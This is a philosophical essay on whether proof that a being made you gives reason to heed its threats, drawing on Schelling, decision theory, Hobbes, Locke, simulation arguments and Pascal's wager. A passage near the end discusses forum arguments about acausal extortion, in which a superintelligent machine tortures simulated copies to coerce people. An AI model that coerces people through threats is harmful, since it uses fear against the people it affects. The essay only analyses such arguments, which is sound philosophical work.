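# Whether evidence of being designed by a creator gives reason to heed its threats

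## The question and the ideas it uses

Suppose a being gives you good evidence that it made you. It shows you the plans it worked from, names a defect in your left kidney that a scan then confirms, and changes the colour of your eyes while you look in a mirror. Then it threatens to hurt you unless you hand over a year's income. If a stranger made the same threat, you would ask how likely he was to carry it out and how much it would hurt. The question is whether the fact that the being made you gives you a reason to comply beyond any that the stranger's threat would give you.

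Theologians first asked the question about God, with punishment after death as the threatened harm. Decision theorists, who study how an agent should choose given its beliefs and desires, have since asked it about designers who build minds to a specification and people who run computer simulations with thinking inhabitants. The arguments draw on several fields, and most of the confusion in them arises because "creator", "threat" and "prediction" each have more than one meaning.

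### What the evidence can show

You might draw four separate conclusions from good evidence that a being made you. The first is that it has power over you, meaning it can hurt you. The second is that it has authority over you, meaning a right to your obedience. The third is that it can predict what you will do. The fourth is that it chose your dispositions, meaning it built you to respond in some ways and not others. Each can be true without the rest, though it is easy to infer one from another because the traditional picture of a creator god includes all four.

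Having power over something is different from having made it. Engineers who build and launch a probe can no longer control it once they lose radio contact, and a mugger can hurt you badly without having made you. In the opening example, you should worry because of the trick with your eyes, which would be just as worrying from a stranger.

Authority is different from power. A judge whose bailiffs have all deserted can still have authority, even though she can no longer enforce her rulings. White (2017), in *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*, compares a supervisor who threatens to fire an employee over late reports with one who threatens to slash his tyres. The employee may well prefer slashed tyres to losing his job, but the supervisor has a right only to fire him. Similarly, a private investigator may refuse to look for your stolen jewels unless you pay her $1,000, but a police detective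 may not, because the detective already owes you the investigation. So the size of a harm does not settle whether anyone has a right to inflict it. Having that right also does not give someone a right to be obeyed. The supervisor may fire the employee, but he does her no wrong if he lets her do so instead of complying. A creator would need a further argument to get from "I made you" to "you must obey me", and it is not obvious what that argument would be. Few people think that a forty-year-old woman must obey her mother because her mother made her.

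Someone can predict what you will do without having created you or having any power over you. A pollster, for example, may know how you will vote. Creators are often poor at predicting what they create. A programmer who writes a strong chess program chooses its dispositions in some detail, such as how it values a bishop and how far ahead it searches, but he usually cannot predict its next move. A creator may also choose no dispositions at all, as when someone starts an evolutionary process and leaves it to produce creatures on its own.

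### Threats, warnings and promises

The difference between a threat and a warning will matter in nearly every case. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a study of bargaining between adversaries, distinguished the two by the speaker's incentives. Someone makes a threat when he says he will do something that he would plainly prefer not to do when the time came. In Schelling's usage, a householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat, because he would prefer not to do it.

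A threat is a stated intention to harm someone unless they comply, where carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off than if it had never made the threat. A warning is a statement of harm that the speaker would do anyway, in its own interest, if the other party did not meet the demand. (White uses "threat" for both.) The standard example of a warning is a letter from a mortgage lender saying that it will repossess the house unless the borrower pays. The lender gets its money back by selling the house, and would sell it even if the letter had never arrived. A borrower who ignores the letter because he has resolved never to give in to threats will lose the house, because he has mistaken a warning for a threat.

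The same test distinguishes a creator's warnings from its threats, even if both use the same words. A creator that says it will erase an idle creature is giving a warning if it would do so because it needs the computer memory for something else. If it says it will torment a creature for refusing, that is a threat when the torment would take effort and gain the creator nothing once the creature had refused.

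A promise is a commitment to do something the other party wants if they comply. The essay *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’* points out that a threatener has nothing to do if the threat works, while a promiser has to deliver if the promise works. Every effective threat also includes a promise. Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, explains that people who expect punishment whatever they do have no reason to change their behaviour, so the threatener must convince them of its restraint as well as its resolve. Myerson adds that the strong tend to find restraint harder to prove. He is writing about powerful countries, but the point also applies to a creator, which may find it much easier to show that it can destroy you than that it will leave you alone if you comply.

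Resolve is also a problem, because by definition the threatener would rather not carry out the threat. Schelling suggests that the threatener can stake its reputation, sign a contract with a third party, or hand the matter to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat. Some of these look unpromising for a creator. If it has one creature and no onlookers, it can stake its reputation only with the creature it is about to harm.

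### A simple rule for complying

Let d be what you would lose by complying, and h the harm the speaker threatens if you refuse. Let p be the probability that the harm would happen if you refused but not if you complied. The simplest rule is to comply when p times h exceeds d.

The words "and only refusal" are there for Myerson's reason. Write r for the chance of the harm if you refuse and c for the chance of it if you comply. Refusing then costs you r × h on average, and complying costs d + c × h. Complying is cheaper when (r − c) × h is greater than d. Myerson measures the force of a threat by this same difference between two probabilities, and it equals p so long as nobody would harm you specifically for complying. (Rival claimants to the creation may break that condition.)

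Suppose d is 10 and h is 100, so the threshold for p is 10/100, or 0.1. Before seeing the evidence, you thought there was a 10 percent chance that the being could hurt you, and that if able it would hurt a refuser half the time and never hurt a complier. Then p is 0.05 and the expected harm from refusing is 5, so you refuse. After seeing the evidence, you think it 90 percent likely that the being can hurt you. If your other guesses stay the same, p rises to 0.45 and the expected harm to 45, so you comply. But suppose you think the being is capricious and, if able, would hurt a complier 45 percent of the time and a refuser 50 percent. Then p is 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.045, and you would do better to keep your money, even though you think the being can very likely hurt you.

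In these examples, evidence about your origins changes only p. It doesn't change d, because giving up the year's income costs you the same whoever demands it. It doesn't change h either, because h is the harm the speaker has named, and any doubt about whether the speaker can deliver it belongs in p. Evidence that a being created you can change p by bearing on what the being can do and what it would want to do. But a stranger with a gun can also change p, and if he brings it to 0.45, you have exactly as much reason to comply with him as with your maker.

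Because h multiplies p, a threatener might hope to succeed by threatening a greater harm. At h = 100,000, the threshold drops to 0.0001. Schelling observed that a threat can be too large only if its size makes people stop believing it. In these terms, p may fall as h rises. Whether p falls fast enough to offset the rise in h is an open question, especially when the threatened harm is infinite.

The rule leaves out authority and timing. If a creator had a right to obedience, that right would be a reason to obey even if p were zero and no threat had been made. The rule also applies only once a threat has been made, so it ignores whether the being would have threatened somebody it expected to refuse. This may be the most important consideration when a creator can predict you or chose what you are like, and decision theorists disagree about how to treat it.

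### Newcomb's problem and the decision theories

Their disagreement is clearest in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives this version. You stand in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99 percent of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that you would leave box A behind. She has made her prediction and left. You can take both boxes or only box B.

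Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act whose causal effects are best, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. Your choice cannot change what is already in box B. Taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if box B is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty. Either way you are $1,000 better off, so a follower of CDT takes both. The predictor has almost certainly foreseen this and left box B empty.

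Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act that would be the best news to learn you had chosen. If you learned that you had taken only box B, you would have a 99 percent chance of $1,000,000, which averages $990,000. If you learned that you had taken both boxes, you would have a 1 percent chance of $1,001,000 and a 99 percent chance of $1,000, which averages $11,000. A follower of EDT therefore takes only box B.

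Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) gives the same answer here for another reason. Under FDT, you choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure everywhere that someone runs or predicts it. They compare you and the predictor's model of you to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but it makes no sense to imagine one giving a different sum while the other stays the same. In the same way, if you imagine yourself taking both boxes, you should imagine that the predictor foresaw it.

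EDT and FDT recommend different choices when box B is transparent too. The predictor now fills box B if she predicts that you would leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. When both are full, a follower of CDT takes both, as before. So does a follower of EDT, because once the million is visible, taking both boxes is evidence of ending up with $1,000 more. A follower of FDT still leaves box A, because people who would leave it are much more likely to find box B full. Someone who would leave the $1,000 sees the million 99 times in 100. When the predictor is wrong about them, they find box B empty and take the $1,000, so they average $990,010. Someone who would take both averages $11,000, because they nearly always find box B empty.

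Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this has the same structure as the philosopher Derek Parfit's problem about a traveller dying in the desert. A driver who is very good at spotting lies will take him to the city only if he is going to pay her $1,000 after they arrive, when she can no longer make him pay. Many people who would take both transparent boxes feel that the traveller should pay.

A correlation can also exist without a predictor. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. On the standard reading, a follower of EDT doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. Followers of CDT and FDT do smoke, because the lesion doesn't depend on a prediction of anyone's choice. Yudkowsky and Soares think the example is badly confused, since it requires the smoker not to know her own desires,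 but they keep it because of its place in the literature. It still helps in thinking about creators. If your creator assigned obedience and good health together at random, through a single gene, forcing yourself to obey won't improve your health. But if it worked out what you would do before deciding how healthy to make you, it is a predictor, as in Newcomb's problem.

Defenders of CDT reply that Newcomb's predictor pays people for being irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she pays for an act, whatever reasoning led to it, and that anyone can take one box. That seems fair, but it will not persuade someone who thinks that nobody can now influence what is in the boxes. FDT also has a gap. Its followers have to consider what would be true if a fixed procedure gave an output that it logically does not give, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of how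 to do this. Newcomb's problem stipulates that the predictor's model matches you. With a creator, it may be far from clear whether its mental model or design of you counts as your decision procedure.

The transparent boxes also illustrate an updateless policy, which is a rule of action that you judge by how well it does across all the situations you might have been in, including those you have since ruled out. "Leave box A if box B is full, take both if it is empty" is such a rule, and its average of $990,010 counts in its favour even when you can see that box B is full. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses whole policies like this. An agent that does so will sometimes knowingly give up money. It is also hard to say which ruled-out situations should count, especially for a creature whose maker might have decided against making it. Applied to threats, the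 idea widens the simple rule, since a readiness to pay may itself attract demands. This is the reason for refusing blackmail as a policy, which comes up again with designers who blackmail what they have made.

### The simulation argument

Several of the later cases involve a simulator, an agent that runs a computation containing other agents and can alter or end it. The reason to take simulators seriously is an argument the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. Let f be the fraction of civilisations like ours that run detailed simulations of their own past, and let N be the average number of such simulations each of those civilisations runs. If each simulation holds about as many people as the original history did, the fraction of people with experiences like ours who are living in simulations is fN/(fN + 1). If f is one in a hundred and N is a million, that is about 99.99 percent.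 Bostrom concluded that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations survive long enough to run such simulations, almost none that could run them choose to, or we are almost certainly in one. He did not claim to know which. Even someone who accepts the third possibility cannot learn from the argument who runs the simulation or whether they want anything from her.

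## A god who made us and threatens punishment

Jews, Christians and Muslims have traditionally believed in one God who made them, can do anything to them, knows what they will do and punishes disobedience. A believer who already intends to obey has little need to ask which of these facts gives her reason to do so. Two seventeenth-century English philosophers disagreed about the answer. Thomas Hobbes thought God's right to rule comes from his power, while John Locke thought we belong to God because he made us.

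### Hobbes on power

Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651), in the chapter "Of the Kingdome of God by Nature", that God has the right to afflict people as he pleases "not as Creator, and Gracious; but as Omnipotent". His argument starts from a state of nature, a condition without government in which everyone has a right to everything, including a right to rule everyone else. People are too equal in strength for anyone to enforce this right, and trying to enforce it leads to war. In his earlier book *De Cive*, Hobbes says that they give the right up out of fear of one another. But a man so strong that all the others together could not resist him would have had no reason to give up his right, so he would still have it. On Hobbes's account, God has this right for the same reason.

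On this argument, a god who didn't make us would have the same right to rule us as one who did, provided that nobody could resist him. In a note to *De Cive*, Hobbes asks the reader to imagine two omnipotent beings and say which would have to obey the other. He expects the answer "neither", and concludes that we are subject to God because we are not omnipotent. He doesn't discuss the case where one of the two had made the other, but his reasoning implies that neither would have to obey in that case either.

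Hobbes also reads God's reply to Job as an argument from power. Job, a good man who has suffered terribly, demands an explanation, and God asks where Job was when God laid the foundations of the earth. On Hobbes's reading, God would be mentioning the creation to show what he can do, rather than to claim authority over what he has made. In chapter 20 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes similarly argues that parents do not gain dominion over a child by begetting it. Dominion goes to whoever can keep the child alive or let it die, so if a mother abandons her baby and a stranger brings it up, the child owes its obedience to the stranger.

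It is less clear that a right to rule creates a duty to obey. In *De Cive*, Hobbes says it does, because a weaker party who despairs of resisting is "obliged" by fear. This is an odd sense of the word, since it also applies to a shopkeeper with a gun to his head. Byron (2021), in *Hobbes on Submission to God*, points out that Hobbes left this claim out of *Leviathan*. On Byron's reading, God's right to rule is only a liberty, meaning that God wrongs nobody, whatever he does to them. A person has a duty to obey only if God has commanded something and she has submitted to him. She submits by acknowledging that God governs human affairs, for instance by praying or swearing an oath, and this includes at least a tacit promise to obey. Hobbes calls people who don't believe in such a God God's enemies rather than his subjects. God may punish them without injustice, but they break no law by disobeying.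 God's position toward them is similar to that of the supervisor who may fire an employee but has no right to his obedience.

The enemies still have their own safety to think about, and Byron says it would be irrational to choose to be the enemy of an omnipotent being. But power alone is not enough, as the earlier example of the capricious being showed. Hobbes insists that God may justly afflict people who have not sinned, and if he afflicted the obedient as often as the disobedient, nobody would gain by obeying. (Pascal's wager, which multiplies a small probability by an infinite reward, and Hume's suggestion that several deities built the world belong with the case of rival creators.)

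Hobbes also says that God rules by threatening punishment, but announcing many of the punishments he has in mind is closer to giving a warning. He calls disease the natural punishment of intemperance, and the violence of enemies the natural punishment of injustice. These would follow whether or not God had announced them. Punishment after death is harder to classify. Announcing it is a warning if the god would inflict it anyway because he thinks justice requires it, but a threat if he hates to cause suffering and announced it only to deter people.

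### The argument from gratitude

Hobbes rejects the view that God requires obedience as gratitude for his benefits.

1. God gave you your life and everything good in it.
2. You owe gratitude to anyone who gives you a great benefit.
3. Gratitude for a benefit as great as life requires obedience.
4. So you owe God obedience.

Suppose a being makes a man in a locked room and keeps him in constant pain until he dies. The man owes his maker nothing, because the first premise is false of him, even though the being made him as fully as any god could. So the argument depends on the benefit, and a creator who uses this argument has to show that it has been good to its creatures as well as having made them. Motive seems to matter too. A farmer who fattens a calf for slaughter gives it plenty of good meals, but it is hard to believe that the calf owes him thanks.

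The third premise fails even for good creators, such as loving parents. A woman whose parents raised her lovingly may owe them a great deal, such as patience, regular visits and help when they are old. But she does not have to marry the man they pick for her, however kind they were. A defender of the argument could say that God has given her far more than her parents did, since he gave her the parents as well. She does seem to owe more gratitude for a greater gift, but it is not clear why a large enough gift would oblige her to obey.

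A threat only weakens the argument. If a man pays for your education and later says he will break your legs unless you do as he tells you, you may still be grateful for the education. But you would be obeying him to protect your legs, and you would have the same reason to obey if he had paid for nothing.

### Locke and the argument from ownership

In section 6 of the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), Locke says that people are all the workmanship of one omnipotent and infinitely wise maker. They are therefore his property, made to last as long as he pleases, not as long as they please one another. Locke uses this to explain why nobody may destroy himself or harm others, even where there is no government. He doesn't need to mention punishment, because on his view anyone who kills a man destroys something that belongs to God.

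A creator who wanted obedience would need a longer argument than the one Locke gives there:

1. Whoever makes a thing owns it.
2. God made you.
3. So God owns you.
4. If someone owns you, you must do what he tells you.
5. So you must do what God tells you.

The obvious problem with the first premise is that it implies parents own their children. Locke knew this, because he was writing against Sir Robert Filmer, who defended absolute monarchy by comparing a king's power to a father's. In the *First Treatise*, Locke answers that a father does not really make his child, because he doesn't know how to construct an eye or a brain and usually isn't thinking about making a child when he conceives one. In his view, God designs the child and knows how the parts work. In the *Second Treatise*, Locke says that parents have authority because they have a duty to look after their children until the children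 can reason for themselves, and that a father who abandons his children loses that authority.

This answers Filmer, but it makes ownership depend on knowing what you are making and intending to make it. A couple who chose every gene in their daughter's body, and understood what each one did, would then have a much better claim to own her than ordinary parents have, yet surely they would not own her. Locke could reply that they don't own her because they worked with materials that God had made. But that reply implies that only a being that made everything from nothing could own anyone. A simulator who built her computer out of metal she found in the ground would not own the people inside it, however carefully she had designed them.

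A cruel creator raises doubts about the fourth premise. You can own a dog, but you may not torture it, because the dog can suffer. If an owned dog has that much protection, an owned person must have at least as much, assuming a person can be owned at all. It is also strange to think that property has duties to its owner. When you own a table, other people have a duty not to take it or break it, but the table has no duties. The law protected slave-owners and made it dangerous for slaves to disobey, but it didn't make disobedience wrong.

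Locke's own conclusion is easier to defend than the longer argument. If you belonged to someone, perhaps you should avoid damaging yourself, as you would avoid damaging a borrowed car. But you would need a further argument to show that you should also hand over a year's income when your owner asked for it.

### Murphy and Geach

Mark Murphy, a philosopher who believes in God, argued in *An Essay on Divine Authority* (2002) that being our creator does not by itself give God authority over us. For Murphy, someone has authority over you when his commands themselves give you decisive reasons to act. A robber has no such authority, because if you know his gun is empty, his demand for your wallet gives you no reason to hand it over. Murphy examines arguments from God's perfection and from what creatures owe their maker, and concludes that none of them shows that every rational creature is already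 under God's authority. He thinks people come under it by submitting to it, and that they have good reason to submit.

Murphy and Hobbes, as Byron reads him, therefore agree that the duty to obey comes only with submission. So it matters whether a creator can get submission by threatening people. Hobbes thought that a promise made out of fear could bind the person who made it. Courts generally disagree, and will not enforce a contract that someone signed at gunpoint. If the courts are right about promises in general, a promise to obey a creator that was extracted by threats adds no reason to obey beyond the threats themselves.

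In *The Moral Law and the Law of God* (1969), the Catholic philosopher Peter Geach says that it is insane to ask why one should obey God's law, because defying an almighty God cannot succeed. He compares such defiance to an axe trying to cut the hand that wields it, and to cheating a man who holds the mortgage on your whole business and knows what you are doing. He expects readers to call this power-worship and accepts the description, but says that worshipping the supreme power is quite different from cringing before earthly powers.

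Creation does come into Geach's argument. He says that it made sense for Prometheus, in the Greek myth, to defy Zeus, because Zeus had not made Prometheus and had only limited power over him. Geach's God made us and also keeps us in existence from moment to moment, so we could not finish a sentence of defiance without his help. But defiance is hopeless because this God sustains us, whether or not he also made us. If one god had made us and another now kept us in existence, by Geach's argument we should obey the second, because that is the one we could not defy.

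Geach's argument is convincing against anyone who hopes to defeat or escape God, but people also refuse orders for other reasons. If God ordered someone to torture a child, she might refuse because she did not want to do it, and her refusal would achieve that whatever God did to her afterwards. John Stuart Mill made a similar point about praise in 1865. He said he would not call a being good unless it was good in the sense in which people are, and that if such a being could send him to hell for this, he would go. This may have been imprudent, but Mill was not assuming that he could defeat or escape God.

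### Whether a simulator would deserve worship

In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers considers the possibility that signs of design in our world point to someone running a simulation. Information Insights' *An Australian philosopher's fascinating argument against God* quotes his conclusion that even if our simulator were our creator, and were all-powerful, all-knowing and all-good, she would not be a god, because she would not be worthy of worship. Chalmers adds that no possible being is worthy of worship. He would respect and admire the God of the Bible, and even be in awe of him, but would not feel bound to worship him.

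Chalmers was more specific about simulators in a 2022 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *David Chalmers on Reality+*. He said a simulator might have great power over our world and know a great deal about it, but need not be good or wise, and would have made only a small part of reality. He compared such a simulator to a demiurge, a local god who works under a higher one. He also said that ethics does not come from whoever created you. That contradicts the ownership argument, and it applies to a god as much as to a simulator.

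The Information Insights essay, a Christian reply that draws on a paper by Parker Settecase, objects that Chalmers gives no argument for his general claim. Most people in history have thought that some qualities would make a being worthy of worship, and Chalmers grants that a perfect God would deserve respect, admiration and awe. The essay asks why, if people deserve these in proportion to their power, knowledge and goodness, a being infinite in all three would not deserve unlimited respect, admiration and awe, and how that would differ from worship.

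The essay is right that Chalmers relies on an intuition here. But its own case rests mainly on God's perfection, and a perfect being who had not made us would be just as powerful, knowledgeable and good. To support a creator's claim in particular, one would have to say that God deserves worship because he made us. The Book of Revelation does this when it calls God worthy of glory because he created all things. This view would need to be backed by some explanation of why making things matters so much, and the most natural explanations are gratitude and ownership again.

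Drob (2023), in *Are you praying to a videogame God?*, agrees with Chalmers about simulators but not about every possible god. He says we would have no more reason to worship a simulator than to venerate a powerful earthly monarch, and that even an infinitely powerful computer that had created us might be sadistic. He thinks a divinity worth worshipping would have to be fundamental to every possible world and essentially good, and that a simulator's power over one world could never establish this. Eric Schwitzgebel, in a reply to *Reality+*, argues that we should very much hope we are not in a simulation, partly because the evils of our world would seem to reflect the cruelty or indifference of whoever runs it. If he is right, anyone who learned that she was simulated would have some evidence against the first premise of the gratitude argument.

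None of this settles whether to do what a simulator says. Althouse's *First of all, if it’s a perfect simulation, maybe we’ll never know* (2021) quotes a newspaper interview in which Chalmers imagines simulators who tell us they will upload us to eternal life only if we worship them in the right way. He says our lives might then change as much as if we had discovered there was a God. This is consistent with his view that simulators do not deserve worship, since you can have an excellent reason to flatter a vain employer who doesn't deserve it. Drob similarly says that praying to a simulator might work the way petitioning a king does.

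### When the maker loses control

Hobbes and Locke give the same advice about a God who both made us and has irresistible power. To tell their views apart, suppose a woman built our simulation and a thief has since stolen the computer. The thief can delete any of us. The builder can still send us messages and prove that she made us, but she can do very little else. The thief and the builder each demand a year's income and threaten to delete you if you refuse.

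As before, let the cost d of complying be 10 and the harm h be 100. Say that p, the probability that you would suffer the harm only if you refused, is 0.4 for the thief and 0.01 for the builder. The expected harm from refusing is then 40 for the thief and 1 for the builder. If Hobbes is right, a maker who has lost control of her creatures has no claim on them, and you should comply with the thief and ignore the builder. The builder's proof that she had made you was good evidence before the theft that she could also delete you, but once you know about the theft, it is very little evidence of what she can do now.

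Suppose that Locke's view is right and extends to builders of simulations, despite the trouble over who made the metal. Then the fact that the builder made you is a reason to do what she asks, in addition to any harm she can threaten. If you can weigh such a reason against costs at all, call its weight a. You should comply when a + p × h is greater than d. Hobbes in effect sets a at zero. If a were 12, you should pay the builder, since 12 + 1 is more than 10, and you should pay even if p were zero or she had only asked politely. Threatening you with something worse would not increase a.

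## When several agents claim to be the creator

In the last case, a thief stole the computer that runs your world, but nobody doubted that the builder had made you. Most claims to have made something are easier to dispute. Suppose a being, A, says it made you and threatens to harm you unless you obey. A's claim may be false because another agent made you, or because you came about by a natural process. Each possibility suggests a way to weaken the threat. A third party, B, can claim to have made you, and may want something different from you. Or someone can explain how A's evidence could exist even if A had nothing to do with you.

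A good rebuttal makes it less likely that A can hurt you, at least if A's power over you comes from having made you. A rival, B, may also punish you for obeying A, which makes obedience dangerous too. Philosophers have mostly discussed this danger in connection with Pascal's wager, where the rivals are gods.

### Pascal's wager

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal set out his wager in rough notes, which his friends published in 1670, eight years after he died. He thought reason cannot tell us whether God exists, but everyone has to bet one way or the other by how they live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* finds three separate arguments for betting on God in the notes. In the first, someone who bets on God gains everything if God exists and loses nothing if he doesn't, while someone who bets against God gets misery if God exists and gains nothing if he doesn't.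 Pascal imagines an opponent who objects that he may be staking too much. The objection is fair, because a religious life takes time and rules out some pleasures, so a person who bets on a God who doesn't exist does lose something.

Pascal's second argument treats God's existence as a coin toss in which you stake your one life. He says it would be reasonable to play if you could win two lives, and foolish not to play if you could win three. Since the prize is an eternity of happiness, you should certainly play. Pascal's third argument doesn't need the chance of God's existing to be exactly one half, which few people think it is. If p is the probability that God exists and the reward is infinite, the expected value of betting on God is p × ∞ plus some finite amount, which is infinite for any p above zero. The expected value of betting against God is finite. So you should bet on God even if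 you think the chance that he exists is only one in a billion.

This argument relies on a reward, and scholars disagree about whether Pascal also thought hell was infinitely bad, but a threat of infinite harm would work the same way. The simple rule is to comply when p is greater than d/h, and d/h shrinks to zero as h grows without limit. A creator who threatened you with endless torment would therefore not need to show you any evidence that it had made you. Neither would a man on a bus who made the same threat, provided you gave him some tiny chance of being able to carry it out. If Pascal's reasoning is right, evidence of creation hardly matters once the threat is large enough.

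### Gods who want opposite things

The French philosopher Denis Diderot replied that an imam could reason just as well this way. In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal’s Wager*, Duncan supposes that one possible god saves only Christians and another saves only Muslims. Christian and Muslim belief then both have infinite expected value, so the wager gives no reason to choose one over the other. It still gives a reason not to be an unbeliever, because unbelief has only finite value.

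An unbeliever might add a third possible god, who saves everyone. That gives unbelief an infinite expected value as well. But a Christian would also be saved by this god, and has the Christian god as a second chance, so unbelief still looks like the worse bet. The unbeliever does better to add a god who saves only sceptics:

| | A god who favours Christians | A god who favours Muslims | A god who favours sceptics | No god |
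|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be a Christian | infinite | finite | finite | finite |
| Be a Muslim | finite | infinite | finite | finite |
| Be an unbeliever | finite | finite | infinite | finite |

Now each choice has the best outcome in exactly one column. The unbeliever only has to admit some chance that a god who favours sceptics exists. As Duncan notes, Hume had already suggested something similar when he wrote that if God were inclined to take offence at human folly, only philosophical sceptics would be entitled to his indulgence.

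Jeff Jordan, who defends Pascal's wager, argues that even with rival gods to choose from, you may still have reason to believe in one of them. He calls this an ecumenical response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* gives two objections. An infinite reward need not come from a god, since a machine might give people unlimited pleasure whatever they believed. There might also be what the philosopher Michael Martin called a "perverse master", a god who punishes those who bet on him and rewards those who don't.

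A rival who punishes you for obeying someone else seems plausible, although a perverse master seems far-fetched. Armies at war often shoot civilians for feeding the other side. If two beings, A and B, each claim to have made you and regard you as their own, B may well be angrier with you for obeying A than for obeying nobody.

### Whether the rivals are equally likely

Duncan argues that the mere possibility of a god who favours sceptics doesn't defeat the wager, though many people think it does, however unlikely that god is. Suppose someone draws a ball from an urn that holds a million, one white and the rest black. A lottery ticket called SAFE BET wins if the ball is black, and another called LONG SHOT wins if it is white. If the prize is a million dollars, you should obviously take SAFE BET. If the prize is infinite happiness, both tickets have the same infinite expected value, but it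 would be absurd to say that it no longer matters which you take.

To avoid the absurdity, Jordan and another defender of the wager, George Schlesinger, have proposed adding a rule that when several choices have infinite expected value, you should take the one most likely to win the infinite prize. Duncan prefers to replace infinity with a finite number, H, large enough to far outweigh anything at stake in this life. SAFE BET is then worth 0.999999 × H and LONG SHOT only 0.000001 × H.

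The philosopher Alan Hájek has objected that a perfect God would not settle for a finite reward when he could always have offered a larger one. He also worries that rival sects would compete by promising ever better heavens. Duncan answers that H only represents the idea that salvation is incomparably good, and does not measure how good it is. This seems fair about heaven, but it would not help someone facing two simulators, one of whom actually threatened to hurt her for ten times as long as the other.

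With H in the table, Christianity is a better bet than unbelief when pC − pS is greater than f/H, where pC is the probability of the god who favours Christians, pS is the probability of the god who favours sceptics, and f is a finite number that combines the worldly gains and losses. Because H is very large, f/H is almost zero, and Christianity is the better bet if pC is even slightly greater than pS. This is the main reply to the many-gods objection. Listing possible gods is not enough, because a god with a scripture and two billion followers may be more probable than one a philosopher invented for the sake of argument.

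Duncan nevertheless thinks that a careful person should not judge the god who favours Christians more probable than the other. He grants that only this god has a scripture, but points out that the Gospels contradict one another, that they were written decades after the events by people who had not witnessed them, and that the texts to include were chosen through a very human process. These are reasons to give the New Testament less weight, but not to give it none, and if H is as large as he says, any weight at all would break the tie. So he needs some consideration on the other side, and he also appeals to moral ones, such as that a good god might prefer an honest doubter to someone who believed for the sake of the prize.

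People have had the same argument about powerful computers. *Is acausal extortion possible?*, a forum post, imagines an alien whose superintelligent machine runs many simulations of you and will torture them unless you do what the alien wants. You are supposed to comply because you might be one of the simulations, even though you have never heard from the alien. The many-gods reply is that for any act the alien might want, another alien might want the opposite. *Is acausal extortion possible?* answers that aliens with very different aims would find some of the same things useful, so their demands would not be random. A commenter on another forum post, *many gods refutation and instrumental goals proper one*, argues similarly that possible future AIs are far from equally likely, because people build AIs to do useful work and a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly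 be useless.

Both are right that the probabilities need not be equal. But to comply with anyone, you would also have to know which are higher, and by how much. Knowing that most aliens would want energy and raw materials doesn't tell you what they would want from you. The commenter concedes that the many-gods reply may succeed in the end, and claims only that it doesn't succeed automatically. *Is acausal extortion possible?* also objects that the reply is no comfort, because it leaves you facing torture whatever you do. That may be true, but the threat gives you no reason to comply if complying wouldn't prevent the torture.

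### A rule for two claimants

The comparison between rivals is easier to use when threats are finite, as most are. Let pA be the probability that A will harm you if you refuse it, and pB the probability that B will harm you if you obey A. Suppose each harm is of size h, and that B leaves you alone if you refuse A. Your expected loss is pA × h if you refuse A and d + pB × h if you obey it. So you should obey A only if pA − pB is greater than d/h. This is the earlier rule about the chance of harm for refusers and compliers, except that B now harms the compliers.

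With d at 10 and h at 100, you should comply with A only if its probability of being your creator exceeds B's by more than 0.1. Suppose pA is 0.45. If A is the only claimant, the expected harm from refusing is 45, so you should comply. If B then appears with a pB of 0.40, complying with A has an expected loss of 10 + 40, or 50. This is worse than 45, so you should refuse. B can therefore change your decision even if it is less likely than A to have made you, provided its probability is within 0.1 of A's.

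The rule assumes that B objects to your obeying A. If B only wants a year's income and doesn't care what you give to anyone else, its demand doesn't cancel A's, and you might have good reason to pay both.

The rule also assumes that A and B threaten equal harms. If the harms differ, the comparison is between pA × hA and d + pB × hB, where hA and hB are the harms they threaten. Even with a probability of only 0.05, B could outbid A by threatening a harm of 1,000, since your expected loss from obeying A would then be 10 + 50. A might respond by raising its own threat. This is the bidding war that worried Hájek, and its only limit is that you may find larger threats harder to believe.

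Under this rule, unlike the wager, being slightly more likely than a rival is not enough by itself to make a claimant worth obeying. If one possible god is one chance in a million more likely than its rival, you should obey it when the stakes are as large as Duncan's H, but ignore both when the stakes are 10 and 100. So a person facing ordinary stakes can often refuse without working out exactly how likely each claimant is.

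### Hume on who might have made the world

So far the rivals have been beings who make conflicting claims. In *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), Hume argued that even if we knew someone had made the world, we would know very little about the maker. Everett (2010), in *An Argument for Humean Creationism*, quotes two of the main passages. In one, a character imagines admiring a ship and assuming its carpenter was a genius. The carpenter turns out to be stupid and to have copied other people's work, and the design owes its excellence to centuries of trial and error. In the same way, someone may have botched many worlds before making this one.

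If a carpenter who built a ship threatened to destroy your house, you would be wrong to infer from the quality of the ship that he could do it. Similarly, if a creator designed your eyes, how well they work is some evidence that the creator could design eyes, but the creator may have copied the design from someone else and may not be able to do anything to your eyes now.

In the second passage, Hume points out that many people join in building a ship or a city, and asks why several deities could not have made a world together. Suppose that ten programmers wrote the simulation you live in, and one of them demands a year's income. She can truthfully say that she made you as much as anyone did. But the other nine may be able to stop her from hurting you, or may punish you for paying her. Joint creation also weakens the argument from ownership. If ten people own a house, one of them usually can't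 sell it without asking the rest, so it is hard to see why one of ten owners could order you about.

Hume also suggests that the world may be the first rough attempt of an infant deity who abandoned it in shame, or the work of a very old deity who has since died and left it to run by itself. In either case, good evidence about who made you would identify someone who is no longer around to carry out a threat. If a voice threatened you today, that evidence would be a reason to think the voice belonged to someone else.

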